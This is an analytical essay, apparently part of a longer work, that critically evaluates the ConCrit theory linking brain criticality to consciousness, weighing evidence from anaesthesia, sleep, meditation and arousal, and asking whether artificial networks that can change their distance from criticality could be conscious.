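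Entropy alone can't support this argument. Ten neurons that each fire half the time, independently of one another, have 10 bits of entropy, the maximum possible, although their branching ratio m is 0. Algom and colleagues restrict the claim to structured patterns and deny that entropy alone is a mechanism of consciousness. They also distinguish the range of patterns a brain could produce from the complexity of any one signal. Toker and colleagues compared drugs using Lempel–Ziv complexity, which describes a single signal, so their results support this part of the framework only indirectly.

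Another quantity, internal susceptibility, measures a system's sensitivity to its own earlier states. In the branching process, it corresponds to the size of the cascade that one extra spike starts. Algom and colleagues interpret this sensitivity as the brain's capacity to monitor and adjust itself.

The last is scale-free activity, which has the same structure over short and long times and over small and large areas. The argument here is mostly an analogy. Spinoza held that the mind understands best what is equally present in the part and in the whole, and Algom and colleagues think scale-free activity is the physical side of such understanding. They acknowledge that river networks and lightning are also scale-free.

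They then argue that rival theories of consciousness each describe part of the same picture.

| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Proposed link to criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | A system's power to affect itself and be affected by itself | Entropy and internal susceptibility express this power |
| Global neuronal workspace theory | "Ignition", a sudden burst of activity that spreads information across the brain | Near a critical point, a small signal can set off a very large response |
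| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback between brain areas | Feedback and forward signals are best balanced near criticality |
| Higher-order theories | A brain state that represents another brain state | Higher areas near criticality pick up and amplify activity elsewhere |
| Entropic brain hypothesis | Brain entropy, which tracks the quality of experience | Entropy is greatest near criticality |

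This agreement is rather easy to get, because so many quantities peak near a critical point that a theory built on almost any of them will fit. The theories also differ on which systems are conscious, and showing that the quantity central to each one grows near criticality doesn't settle that dispute.

Experimental evidence was still limited when Walter and Hinterberger (2022), in *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, searched the literature up to 2021. They found 71 publications, of which 36 were original articles, and 16 of those had human data. The ten studies of electrical or magnetic recordings used at least six kinds of measure, which Walter and Hinterberger say makes it hard to generalise from them.

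### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak version of ConCrit is that being closer to criticality makes experience more likely or more intense. The strong version is that criticality is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so every significant change in a system's conscious state must come with a measurable change in its distance to criticality. A single well-measured counterexample would refute the strong version, but several might not refute the weak version, because it concerns a tendency.

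Algom and colleagues don't commit plainly to either version. They write that criticality is not "the only possible route" to conscious experience, which denies that it is necessary in general. Yet they also identify near-critical brain activity with conscious experience, as one reality under two descriptions. That identity is as strict as the strong version, because if both descriptions refer to the same thing, neither can apply without the other. The two statements are consistent only if the identity holds within a limited class of systems, so their position depends on which systems that class includes.

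### Sandpiles and random networks

If criticality were sufficient for consciousness, a sandpile would be conscious, since it returns to its critical slope by itself. In the standard model, a sandpile is a grid of squares that spill grains onto their neighbours when they are too full. It has an enormous number of arrangements, its response to a grain depends on its earlier avalanches, and the avalanche sizes follow a power law. Algom and colleagues use the sandpile as an example of how nature organises itself towards critical states, so they can hardly object that it isn't critical.

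Artificial networks provide another example. A wide ReLU network with random weights of variance 2 is at its critical point before it has learned anything, and a designer can build one in seconds. In the talk summary *The ConCrit Framework*, Shriki, a proponent of the framework, describes recurrent network models that approach criticality as they become better at representing information.

One possible response is to accept that a sandpile is conscious in some minimal way. Following Spinoza, Algom and colleagues define consciousness as "any mental aspect of any bodily activity", and on this view even a stone has a mental side, though a very poor one. But a heap of sand far from its critical slope would also be conscious, so criticality isn't necessary for consciousness in this broad sense. It could only affect how rich or reflective a mental life is. Algom and colleagues also tie that richness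 to the complexity of the body, which lets a brain rank above a sandpile without any appeal to criticality.

Their main response is to narrow the claim. They explain that ConCrit applies to biological systems whose consciousness researchers can assess independently, by behavioural and clinical criteria. Algom and Shriki had not specified which systems they meant by "a system capable of conscious experience", and the October article treats the phrase as limiting the claim's scope. Within that scope, being closer to criticality should go with being more conscious, but the framework makes no prediction about other systems.

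Restricting ConCrit to brains deals with the sandpile, but it also means that an artificial network's closeness to criticality would be no evidence for or against its being conscious. Similarly, a temperature of 39 °C indicates fever in a person but not in a cup of tea, because the threshold comes from people and applies only to them.

The word "biological" is mainly what excludes artificial systems. Doctors judge consciousness partly by whether a patient answers questions and follows instructions, and a language model does both, so it would qualify on behavioural criteria alone. Algom and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that consciousness depends on the substrate as well as the dynamics, and they leave the question of artificial systems to future work.

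According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), theories of consciousness differ over the coarsest level of description that still includes everything consciousness depends on. If that level is a system's dynamics, a brain and a chip with the same dynamics are equally conscious. If it is a lower level, such as the cells and their chemistry, matching the dynamics isn't enough. Criticality is a property of the dynamics, so if the substrate also matters, criticality is sufficient for consciousness only in the right substrate. Algom and colleagues have not yet said what makes a substrate right.

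Researchers have tried to narrow the notion of criticality without appealing to biology. *Critical integration in neural and cognitive systems* responds to the objection that power laws are too common in nature to reveal anything specific to cognition. Drawing on integrated information theory, it proposes understanding criticality as a system's susceptibility to changes in its own integration. This might exclude some critical systems that nobody thinks are conscious, but without a calculation it isn't obvious that it excludes a sandpile model, whose squares also act on one another.

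### Sufficiency inside the brain

Even with the scope condition, evidence from biology still counts against the strong version. Varley and colleagues point out that researchers have found signs of criticality in cultured neurons, isolated turtle brains and anaesthetised animals, and they conclude that criticality alone is not sufficient for awareness. Algom and colleagues could exclude the cultures and turtle brains, because nobody can assess their consciousness by behaviour, but they can't exclude the anaesthetised animals, because loss of consciousness under anaesthesia is one of the framework's main examples.

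The anaesthetised cat's branching parameter m, about 0.98, matches the median of Wilting and Priesemann's recordings, which include waking animals. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on being near criticality can reply that only comparisons within one brain count, because different species and brain areas may operate at different distances from criticality.

Varley and colleagues' macaque recordings allow a comparison of that kind. The gap in the exponent relation, which should be zero at criticality, can be calculated for each recording. It ranged from 0.07 to 1.28 across four waking recordings and was 0.33 and 0.62 in the two under propofol. By this test the anaesthetised brain was no further from criticality than the waking one, although its avalanches were far smaller and fitted a power law over a much narrower range. Either the strong version of the claim is false or the exponent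 relation is a poor measure of the distance from criticality that matters for consciousness. Defenders who choose the second explanation should be careful about using the same relation elsewhere as evidence that waking brains are critical.

### Dreaming without responding

The strong version also requires that nobody is conscious far from criticality. REM sleep could provide exceptions, because people often have vivid experiences in it without responding to the world. If the position claim is right, the brain should be nearer to criticality in REM sleep than in dreamless sleep.

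The d2 measurements in rats and mice fit this prediction, but the human depth recordings of Priesemann and colleagues contradict it. Walter and Hinterberger write that what appear to be the same recordings show the largest avalanches in REM sleep, which would favour the position claim, but Priesemann and colleagues reported the reverse.

*The Criticality of Consciousness*, a theoretical paper, proposes that the ratio of excitation to inhibition falls into the subcritical range in every NREM episode and makes brief supercritical excursions during REM episodes. In this account, the avalanches themselves do not become supercritical, which would cause a seizure. If this is right, dreaming and dreamlessly sleeping brains are on opposite sides of the critical point, and the dreaming brain need not be closer to it.

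Sleep stages are also only a rough guide to experience. Varley and colleagues note that awareness can persist in NREM sleep even when a sleeper appears unconscious, and a rat can't report a dream. A better test would be to wake people repeatedly from the same stage, ask whether they had been dreaming, and compare the distance to criticality in the minute before they woke between awakenings with and without dreams. Sooter and colleagues found that d2 tracks simulated changes of state accurately with windows longer than about 30 seconds, so a minute of recording might be enough. But they have applied it only to spikes so far, and they caution against comparing d2 values from spikes with values from other signals.

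Ketamine gives the position claim its best support because people can be unresponsive on it and still have experiences. *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, a review, describes an experiment in which six people received each of three anaesthetics and all became unresponsive. All six people on ketamine reported dreams afterwards, and none of those on propofol or xenon did, although one person on xenon had a vague impression from just before waking. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, electrical recordings from the resting brain in the same comparison showed dynamics nearer to criticality under ketamine than under propofol or xenon. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* describes the same pattern but appears to rest on the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

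Varley and colleagues' claim that ketamine preserves a waking range of avalanches in macaques depends on one of their two ketamine sessions. The seven fitted avalanche values published for that session are exactly the same as those for its paired waking recording, probably because of a copying error. In the other session, avalanche sizes followed a power law only up to 60, compared with 196 in the paired waking recording and 40 and 56 under propofol. Complexity fell by about 35% under ketamine and 91% under propofol, and this difference doesn't depend on the duplicated values, since the complexity values are all distinct.

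Overall, the ketamine results favour a link between experience and criticality. The pair correlation function is an exception, because it fell even in people having a psychedelic experience on a low dose.

### States that look alike, and minds that grow quiet

Some studies find similar signs of criticality in waking and sleep. *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* reports that in rats, the average number of spikes in an avalanche grew with its duration in the same way in waking, slow-wave sleep and REM sleep. The relation between exponents expected at criticality held quite well, with a gap of 0.08 in the neocortex and 0.04 in the hippocampus. The researchers suggest that near-critical dynamics may be necessary, but not sufficient, for complex neural activity.

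If these avalanches are the right measure, the strong version fails, because consciousness changes while the brain's distance from criticality does not. The weak version can't explain why the brain is conscious in only some states, because the brain meets the condition it proposes in all of them. That condition could still be necessary for consciousness. Defenders of the position claim can reasonably reply that avalanche analysis ignores the silent periods of slow-wave sleep. But if they do, they can't also cite power-law avalanches in waking brains as strong evidence for their view.

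Evidence from fully awake people complicates the link between closeness to criticality and richness of experience. Algom and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Fagerholm and colleagues found that focused attention makes brain dynamics subcritical. Someone concentrating hard is certainly conscious, though arguably aware of fewer things at once, which would fit the weak version.

Meditation is harder to reconcile with the idea that closeness to criticality makes experience richer, which implies that emptying the mind should move the brain away from criticality. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) reports a shift toward it, and relates the depth of absorption to what Metzinger calls minimal phenomenal experience, in which the content of experience fades while a basic awareness remains. Algom and colleagues could say that closeness determines the range of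 experiences a brain could have, and that a meditator uses only part of that range. This is consistent with how they define entropy, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a report of an empty mind would no longer count against it.

The evidence on meditation is also mixed. The loss of long-range correlations in experienced meditators suggests a shift away from criticality. Another proposed sign of being near criticality is a strong brain response to an unexpected sound in a regular series. According to a 2022 review cited in the absorption study, neither focused attention nor open-awareness meditation changed this response compared with watching a silent film.

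Prolonged wakefulness is a further problem for the strong version. Hengen told Neuroscience News that "Brains need to reach criticality to think, remember and learn." Yet staying awake for a long time moved both his rats and the sleep-deprived volunteers away from criticality. They may have thought less well, but they didn't lose consciousness. If the strong version allows for such drift, it needs to specify how far from criticality a brain can move before it loses consciousness.

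### Criticality or arousal

Even if better measurements showed that the brain is closer to criticality in every conscious state than in any unconscious one, arousal could explain the pattern. The neuromodulators that keep an animal awake might move the cortex towards criticality and separately sustain consciousness. Closeness to criticality and consciousness would then rise and fall together without either affecting the other.

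d2 followed rats' and mice's muscle activity even within a single state of sleep or waking. An animal is conscious whether it sits still or runs about, so some of the variation in d2 doesn't reflect whether it is conscious. *Arousal-driven critical roaming reproduces human functional connectivity dynamics* suggests that something similar happens in people. In its model of brain scans, slow changes in overall excitability move the resting brain back and forth across the boundaries between regimes where its pattern of connections changes slowly and regimes where it changes quickly. Models with fixed settings fitted the scans less well.

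The weak version can accommodate such variation by predicting that the intensity of experience varies with it. Researchers could test this by interrupting resting people at random moments, asking how vivid their experience had just been, and checking whether the answers track distance to criticality after controlling for arousal. If arousal predicted the answers just as well, criticality would add little to the explanation.

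Algom and colleagues might reply that the question of cause doesn't arise, because they regard near-critical activity and experience as the same process. But if distance to criticality follows arousal more closely than it follows experience, then the two aren't the same process, so the objection applies to their view at least as much as to a causal one.

Patients who recover wakefulness but not awareness after a brain injury would help to separate the explanations. They open their eyes and may have a sleep-wake cycle, but show no sign of awareness. If criticality mainly follows arousal, their brains should be closer to it when they are awake than when they are asleep, whereas the position claim predicts that they stay far from it throughout. Most of the patient studies that Gervais and colleagues collected can't test this, because they pooled minimally conscious patients with unresponsive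 ones.

ConCrit also predicts that brain regions closer to criticality contribute more to consciousness, which doesn't obviously follow from arousal. Algom and colleagues expect these regions to be the higher areas that combine information over long periods. Wilting and colleagues cite macaque recordings in which activity lasted longer in such areas, which fits the expected location of the regions closest to criticality. A different experiment would be needed to show that consciousness depends on these regions because they are close to criticality and not because of their connections.

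### Near in layers and near in time

Claims about artificial networks and claims about brains can also use the word "near" for different things.

| | Layers of a feedforward network | Cortex over time |
|---|---|---|
| One step | One layer | About 4 ms |
| Critical value | χ = 1 | m = 1 |
| What neither grows nor shrinks | The difference between two inputs | The activity itself |
| Does an effect return to the same units? | No | Yes |

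The last row matters most for ConCrit. In a single pass through a feedforward network of 100 layers, a change in layer 10 affects only layers 11 to 100, so no unit receives the effects of its own earlier activity. Internal susceptibility, the sensitivity of a system to its own earlier states, therefore has no counterpart within a single pass, even if χ is exactly 1. Vock and Meisel's measurements of image classifiers can show that a network preserves differences between pictures very well, but they don't address internal susceptibility, which Algom and colleagues associate with self-monitoring.

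A reservoir has this property because its neurons feed back into one another. A language model has it indirectly while it writes, since its output becomes part of its next input. Researchers could record some quantity at each token and calculate d2 for the series. But Sooter and colleagues defined d2 for a single number that changes over time, and a language model has thousands of numbers per token in every layer. The average of one layer, one number within it and the probability of the chosen token could each give a different distance, and ConCrit doesn't specify which one matters.

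The term "criticality" is vague even when applied only to brains. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, Shew says that thousands of parameters control a real system, so criticality is "no longer a point" but "a large volume" in the space of all their possible values. Even a deep network with two variances has a line of critical settings, and those settings train differently. With thousands of parameters, two systems can both be critical and have almost nothing else in common. This is another reason to doubt that criticality could be sufficient for anything as specific as consciousness.

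Algom and colleagues further broaden what counts as near-critical. They suggest that the brain's uneven wiring may stretch the critical point into a Griffiths phase, a range of conditions in which near-critical behaviour persists without fine adjustment. They also accept that the brain may have several kinds of criticality at once, including the boundary for avalanches and the edge of chaos, and may shift between them. This is probably biologically accurate, but it makes the claim that consciousness depends on the brain's position near criticality easy to defend against contrary evidence. If anaesthesia moves the brain away from one boundary but leaves it near another, a defender can pick whichever boundary fits the claim.

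To make the claim that consciousness depends on being near criticality testable, its defenders would have to specify the boundary, and how close counts as near, before they see the recordings. Toker and colleagues did not do this when they located the edge of chaos.

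## Whether consciousness depends on being able to change the distance

An animal can move away from criticality without losing consciousness. Hengen told Middlebrooks that a rat's brain activity doesn't look critical when it presses a lever for the 25,000th time, but does again as soon as the rat walks away. The sleep-deprived volunteers also drifted away from criticality and stayed conscious. These cases are hard to reconcile with the position claim and are the main reason to take the capacity claim seriously. If consciousness depends on the ability to change one's distance to criticality, the rat can stay conscious at the lever because it still has that ability there.

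### Who comes close to the claim

Some neuroscientists value this ability for reasons unrelated to consciousness. In Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point*, Priesemann explains that the best distance depends on whether a brain has to combine a lot of information or just react quickly. Hengen similarly says that when the basketball player Caitlin Clark takes her ten-thousandth jump shot, her brain should settle into a simple, well-practised pattern and ignore everything else, then return to its more flexible state. He credits Shew with comparing this flexibility to that of an F-16 fighter jet, which can turn at once because it is barely stable, while a very stable 747 takes great force to turn.

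*The Criticality of Consciousness*, by Don Tucker, Phan Luu and Karl Friston, comes closest to making a capacity claim about consciousness. It describes perception as a compromise between the brain's expectations, weighted by a control called E, and sensory evidence, weighted by another called I. Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 °C and a thermometer reads 26 °C. In the simplest version of such a model, equal weights give an estimate of 23 °C. Doubling E alone gives 22 °C, and doubling I alone gives 24 °C.

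Tucker, Luu and Friston propose that people feel a rise in E as elation and a rise in I as anxiety. A constant balance would serve a person badly, they argue, because creative work calls for more elation and danger calls for more anxiety. The balance also shifts over the day, towards E in the morning and towards I in the afternoon. But although they call these variations integral to their hypothesis, they place consciousness at the exact balance of E and I, which they identify with criticality. That makes theirs a position claim that allows for excursions. (Nothing special happens at equal weights in the thermometer example. Their case that something does in the brain rests on more complicated models.)

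The capacity claim is a reconstruction that none of these researchers states. It takes the ability that Priesemann, Hengen and Shew value for computation and makes consciousness depend on it. Other researchers write about capacity and consciousness in other senses. Algom and colleagues mean the range of activity patterns that a brain could produce. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025) uses "consciousness capacity" for something that declines under anaesthesia and in deep sleep. Neither sense is the ability to change the distance from criticality, since a brain could have a wide range of patterns at one fixed distance.

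### What "able to change" could mean

The claim has at least three readings:

- **Displacement reading:** something can move the system closer to criticality or further from it.
- **Mechanism reading:** the system contains mechanisms that move it.
- **Needs reading:** the system moves itself to suit its own needs.

| System | Can something move it? | Do its own mechanisms move it? | Does it move to suit its own needs? |
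|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of iron | Yes, by heating it | No | No |
| Sandpile | Yes, by tilting it | Yes, through avalanches | No |
| Reservoir with fixed weights | Yes, by rescaling the weights | No | No |
| Reservoir with flow control | Yes | Yes | No, the designer picks the target |
| Language model with frozen weights | Yes, by editing the weights | None in the standard design | No |
| Awake mammal | Yes, with a drug | Yes | Probably |

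The displacement reading excludes no system in the table. If the ability to be conscious required only that someone could change the system, a piece of iron and every artificial network would meet the requirement.

The mechanism reading is stricter. *Quantifying plasticity* (2026) makes the same distinction between a control parameter imposed from outside and plasticity that tunes the system from within. But the sandpile, already a problem for the position claim, also meets this stricter condition.

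The mechanism reading also depends on where the system ends. If the whole brain counts as the conscious system, it regulates its own distance from criticality. But if only the cortex counts, deeper cells that release neuromodulators change that distance from outside, much as an engineer does for a reservoir network. The same choice arises for a language model and a separate program that adjusts its settings. Whether a system can be conscious should hardly depend on which parts we group together.

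### Unconscious brains that keep the ability

A person under propofol keeps the ability on the first two readings. The anaesthetist can lower the dose, and the synapses and neuromodulators that normally change the cortex's distance from criticality are still there. Anaesthetised cats and rats even shifted between more and less critical states without any change by the experimenters. So the ability is not sufficient for being conscious at a given moment.

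A defender could reply that the ability has to be ready for use. A pianist in handcuffs still knows how to play but can't play now, and similarly a person under propofol can't return to the waking distance until the drug wears off. This distinction is fair, and it may answer the objection from anaesthesia.

Sleep is still a counterexample to the claim that consciousness depends on being able to change the distance from criticality. Tucker, Luu and Friston describe sleep as a "limit-cycle controller", a control process that repeats the same loop. NREM sleep relieves one kind of pressure and REM sleep relieves the other, so that the brain starts the next day near its balance point. On this account, a sleeping brain moves much further from criticality than a waking one, does so by its own mechanisms, and benefits from it. A loud noise can bring it back within seconds. A person in dreamless NREM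 sleep therefore has the ability on all three readings, both available and in use, but is unconscious.

Tucker, Luu and Friston go further and call both NREM and REM sleep unconscious, which is hard to reconcile with dreaming. But the argument requires only that dreamless episodes occur, which most people would accept.

### A brain held at its waking distance

The opposite case is a conscious brain that can't change its distance from criticality. Suppose a device could hold an awake person's cortex at its usual distance for an hour by continuously measuring the branching ratio m and adjusting inhibition to keep it at 0.98. Nobody can do this today. Measuring the distance from a recording takes tens of seconds or more, so a device that relied on recordings would miss any faster shift.

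The position claim predicts that the person's experience would continue, because the brain's distance from criticality stays the same. If consciousness requires a brain to keep changing that distance, the experience should stop.

It is hard to believe that fixing a person's distance from criticality would make her unconscious. She might well lose some skills. If Wilting and colleagues are right about fast retuning, she would find it harder to switch between watching a whole scene and following one object. If the model of free recall is right, she might remember fewer pictures. But people who are bad at these things are still conscious. Even Tucker, Luu and Friston's account seems to imply that she would be conscious. If elation and anxiety are shifts in the balance, holding the balance fixed would leave her without either feeling, but it would also keep her at the point where they think consciousness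 arises.

Perhaps consciousness requires only the ability to change the distance, whether or not the person uses it. Suppose the device acts only if m starts to leave a narrow range around 0.98, and for one minute m happens to stay inside that range. The device does nothing, so every neuron fires exactly as it would have without it, and the person would describe what she sees in the same words. Yet during that minute her cortex could not have left the range. If having the ability were necessary, her experience would have vanished when the researchers switched the device on, without any difference in her brain activity or in anything she said.

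Some theories do give weight to what a brain could have done but didn't. Moyal and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamic Computation in Visual Thalamocortical Networks*, describe one in which a system's representational capacity depends on all the paths its activity could take over a limited time. They report that Fekete and colleagues tested this idea on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, treating the possible activity patterns as a shape and counting its holes at different scales. A hole is a region that the activity goes around but never enters. The shape became more complex as the monkeys' arousal increased, from anaesthesia through drowsiness to active perception.

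On such a theory, the standby device could make a difference even while it does nothing, because it rules out the paths that leave the waking range. Moyal and Edelman note that a percept usually takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to form and that the most complex representations may take seconds. All the paths of that length within the waking range would remain, so the theory would predict at most a somewhat poorer experience.

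The defender could still reply that the device blocks the ability without removing it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. To remove it, researchers would have to freeze the synapses and neuromodulators too. Stopping slow synaptic changes for an hour would probably keep the person from forming lasting memories, but people with severe amnesia can't form them either, and they are conscious. Freezing neuromodulators at their waking levels is harder to judge, because no comparable patients exist. I know of no reason to think that experience would stop, but intuitions about such an unusual case are weak evidence.

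### Which systems, not which moments

The capacity claim is easier to defend if it is about which systems can be conscious at all. Unlike a stone, a person under propofol can be conscious, in the sense that she was this morning and will be this evening. Neither she nor a dreamless sleeper is then a counterexample.

*A Regional Dopamine-Serotonin Control Model of Conscious State* (2025) gives this kind of claim a mathematical form. It combines four properties of a system (recurrence, integration, diversity and energy reserve) into a score, Φ, and sets

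Ψmax = M(Φ),

where Ψmax is a ceiling on how conscious the system can be, and M is a function that never decreases. A better substrate can raise the ceiling but can't lower it. Anaesthesia can then bring a person's present level close to zero while the ceiling stays where it was.

The same paper treats critical dynamics as a candidate property of a capable substrate. It calls the stronger idea, that a system without critical dynamics has no capacity for consciousness, a hypothesis that nobody can evaluate without separate measures of experience. The four properties in the score do not include a system's ability to change its distance to criticality, so anyone who claims that the capacity for consciousness depends on this ability would have to argue for adding it.

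The best argument for adding this requirement starts from an old objection to the idea that brains are critical. The physicist Gerardo Ortiz told Quanta Magazine that any disturbance would push a finely tuned system away from its critical point. Synapses keep changing, so on this argument every brain that stays near criticality for long must be able to regulate itself.

The argument shows that a brain needs to be able to change its distance from criticality, but not that this ability is part of experience. A person whose heart stops loses consciousness within seconds, yet hardly anyone thinks that pumping blood is part of experience. The heartbeat matters because it supplies the brain with oxygen, and on this argument regulation matters because it keeps the brain near criticality. The argument therefore depends on the position claim. It also doesn't apply to an artificial network whose weights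 never drift, because such a network can stay at the same distance without correcting anything.

A defender could drop this argument and point out that every creature people agree is conscious can change its distance to criticality. But these creatures also have neurons, a metabolism and a long evolutionary history, so the observation supports those requirements equally well. To tell the requirements apart, we would need a system that is clearly conscious but cannot change its distance, or one that can change it but clearly could never be conscious.

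### What a fixed network cannot reveal

The ability to change the distance from criticality matters for a different reason: researchers depend on it to discover any link between criticality and consciousness. Walter and Hinterberger describe critical dynamics as a strong candidate for a "surrogate measure" of consciousness, meaning something researchers can measure in place of consciousness itself. Before researchers can trust a surrogate, they have to compare it with consciousness in cases where both vary. They can do this with brains because brains move between waking, sleep and anaesthesia, and researchers can check by other means whether the person was conscious.

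Suppose that d2 is about 0.01 in five recordings of a person's brain during waking and about 0.03 in five during dreamless sleep. The person's state could then be guessed from d2. Now suppose that ten recordings of an artificial network with fixed weights and steady input all give a d2 of exactly 0.01. A correlation between d2 and consciousness cannot be calculated for this network, because the formula divides by the spread of the d2 values, which is zero.

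This does not show whether the network is conscious. It could be conscious all the time or never, and the recordings would look the same. If a woman had never slept, fainted or had an anaesthetic, researchers could not use recordings of her brain alone to learn how its distance to criticality relates to consciousness, but nobody would doubt that she was conscious when she said so. The researchers would only lack evidence, because they would have no unconscious state to compare with her conscious one. The capacity claim may appeal to people partly because they mistake this lack of evidence for a lack of consciousness.

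A change in distance also isn't enough evidence without an independent way to check what it does to experience. Meditation provides both the change and the check. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* reports on people who changed their own state while awake and could describe how absorbed they had been. This can show how distance relates to the character of an experience, but not to its presence, because the meditators were conscious throughout.

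If an artificial network changed its distance from criticality, researchers would still need an independent assessment of consciousness to compare with that change. A language model's descriptions of experience would be hard to interpret, because it learned from what people have written about theirs. For the same reason, the ConCrit framework's restriction to biological systems whose consciousness researchers can assess independently is sensible. The restriction covers the systems in which the claim can be tested, and consciousness may or may not extend beyond them.

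### A reservoir that sleeps at night

If the ability to change their distance from criticality were what artificial networks lacked, it would be easy to supply. In a reservoir with flow control, each neuron adjusts its gain until the spectral radius reaches a target. A clock could set that target to 0.95 from seven in the morning until eleven at night and to 0.5 overnight. The effect of an input would then fade far sooner by night than by day.

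The change would also be gradual. If each step altered the gains by a thousandth of the difference the rule computes, and the average squared output stayed at 0.1, the radius would take about 58,000 steps to fall from 0.95 to 0.51. At a thousand steps per second, the reservoir's equivalent of falling asleep would take about a minute.

This reservoir satisfies both the displacement reading and the mechanism reading. It measures its own activity, corrects itself and alternates between two distances every day, and it needs only flow control and a clock to do so. If being able to change distance, on either reading, is enough to make a system a candidate for consciousness, then this reservoir is a candidate. If the ability is merely necessary, then adding a clock can supply it. Either way, the claim doesn't identify a deep difference between brains and artificial networks.

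The remaining reading concerns needs. The clock lowers the radius at eleven whether or not the reservoir would benefit, whereas a tired animal sleeps because it needs sleep. An engineer could narrow this difference too by putting the reservoir in a robot that lowers the radius when the battery runs low and raises it again when the robot has recharged or its predictions have become too inaccurate. The changes would then respond to the robot's own condition.

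One could object that these are the designer's needs and not the robot's. The strongest version of this objection is that failed regulation has different consequences for a robot and a living cell. A robot with a flat battery stops and works again once someone charges it, but a cell without energy falls apart, so the cell has something at stake in keeping itself going. This difference may matter for consciousness. The energy reserve in the substrate score may also suggest this, although a battery is an energy reserve too.

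But even if the needs reading also requires a living body, some very simple organisms may meet it. Shew told Middlebrooks about the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards food when it can sense any. When it can't, it swims in straight runs in random directions, and the lengths of the runs follow a power law. He is 95% confident that the chemical network controlling these movements is then critical, and he thinks this helps the bacterium search for food. Nobody in the conversation cites a measurement of the network's distance to criticality, and other processes can produce power laws. If Shew is right, though, a single cell changes its distance to criticality to suit the needs of its living body, and few people would conclude that it can be conscious.

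The ability to change the distance could still be necessary, together with a living body and other things, but it is doubtful that it would contribute much. Someone who requires a living body would say that the robot can't be conscious, even if every change of distance perfectly suits its condition. They would presumably say that the awake person is still conscious when a device holds their cortex at a fixed distance from criticality. Both verdicts depend on the body, and the ability to change the distance makes no difference to either. A defender would also have to explain why the regulated quantity should be the distance to criticality when living bodies regulate so many others, such as temperature and blood sugar.

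Tucker, Luu and Friston offer a partial answer. They trace the systems that control excitation and inhibition to parts of the brain that also regulate the internal organs, and suggest that the whole forebrain may have evolved as a kind of organ for feeling the body's state. If they are right, a body's needs are felt through shifts in the balance between excitation and inhibition, not through blood sugar levels alone. This would give the needs reading some content that a clock or a battery gauge lacks. But their account of the anatomy is speculative, and it explains why some experiences feel urgent or hopeful better than why there is any experience at all. On their own hypothesis, a person whose balance stayed fixed would be in the best position to have an experience.
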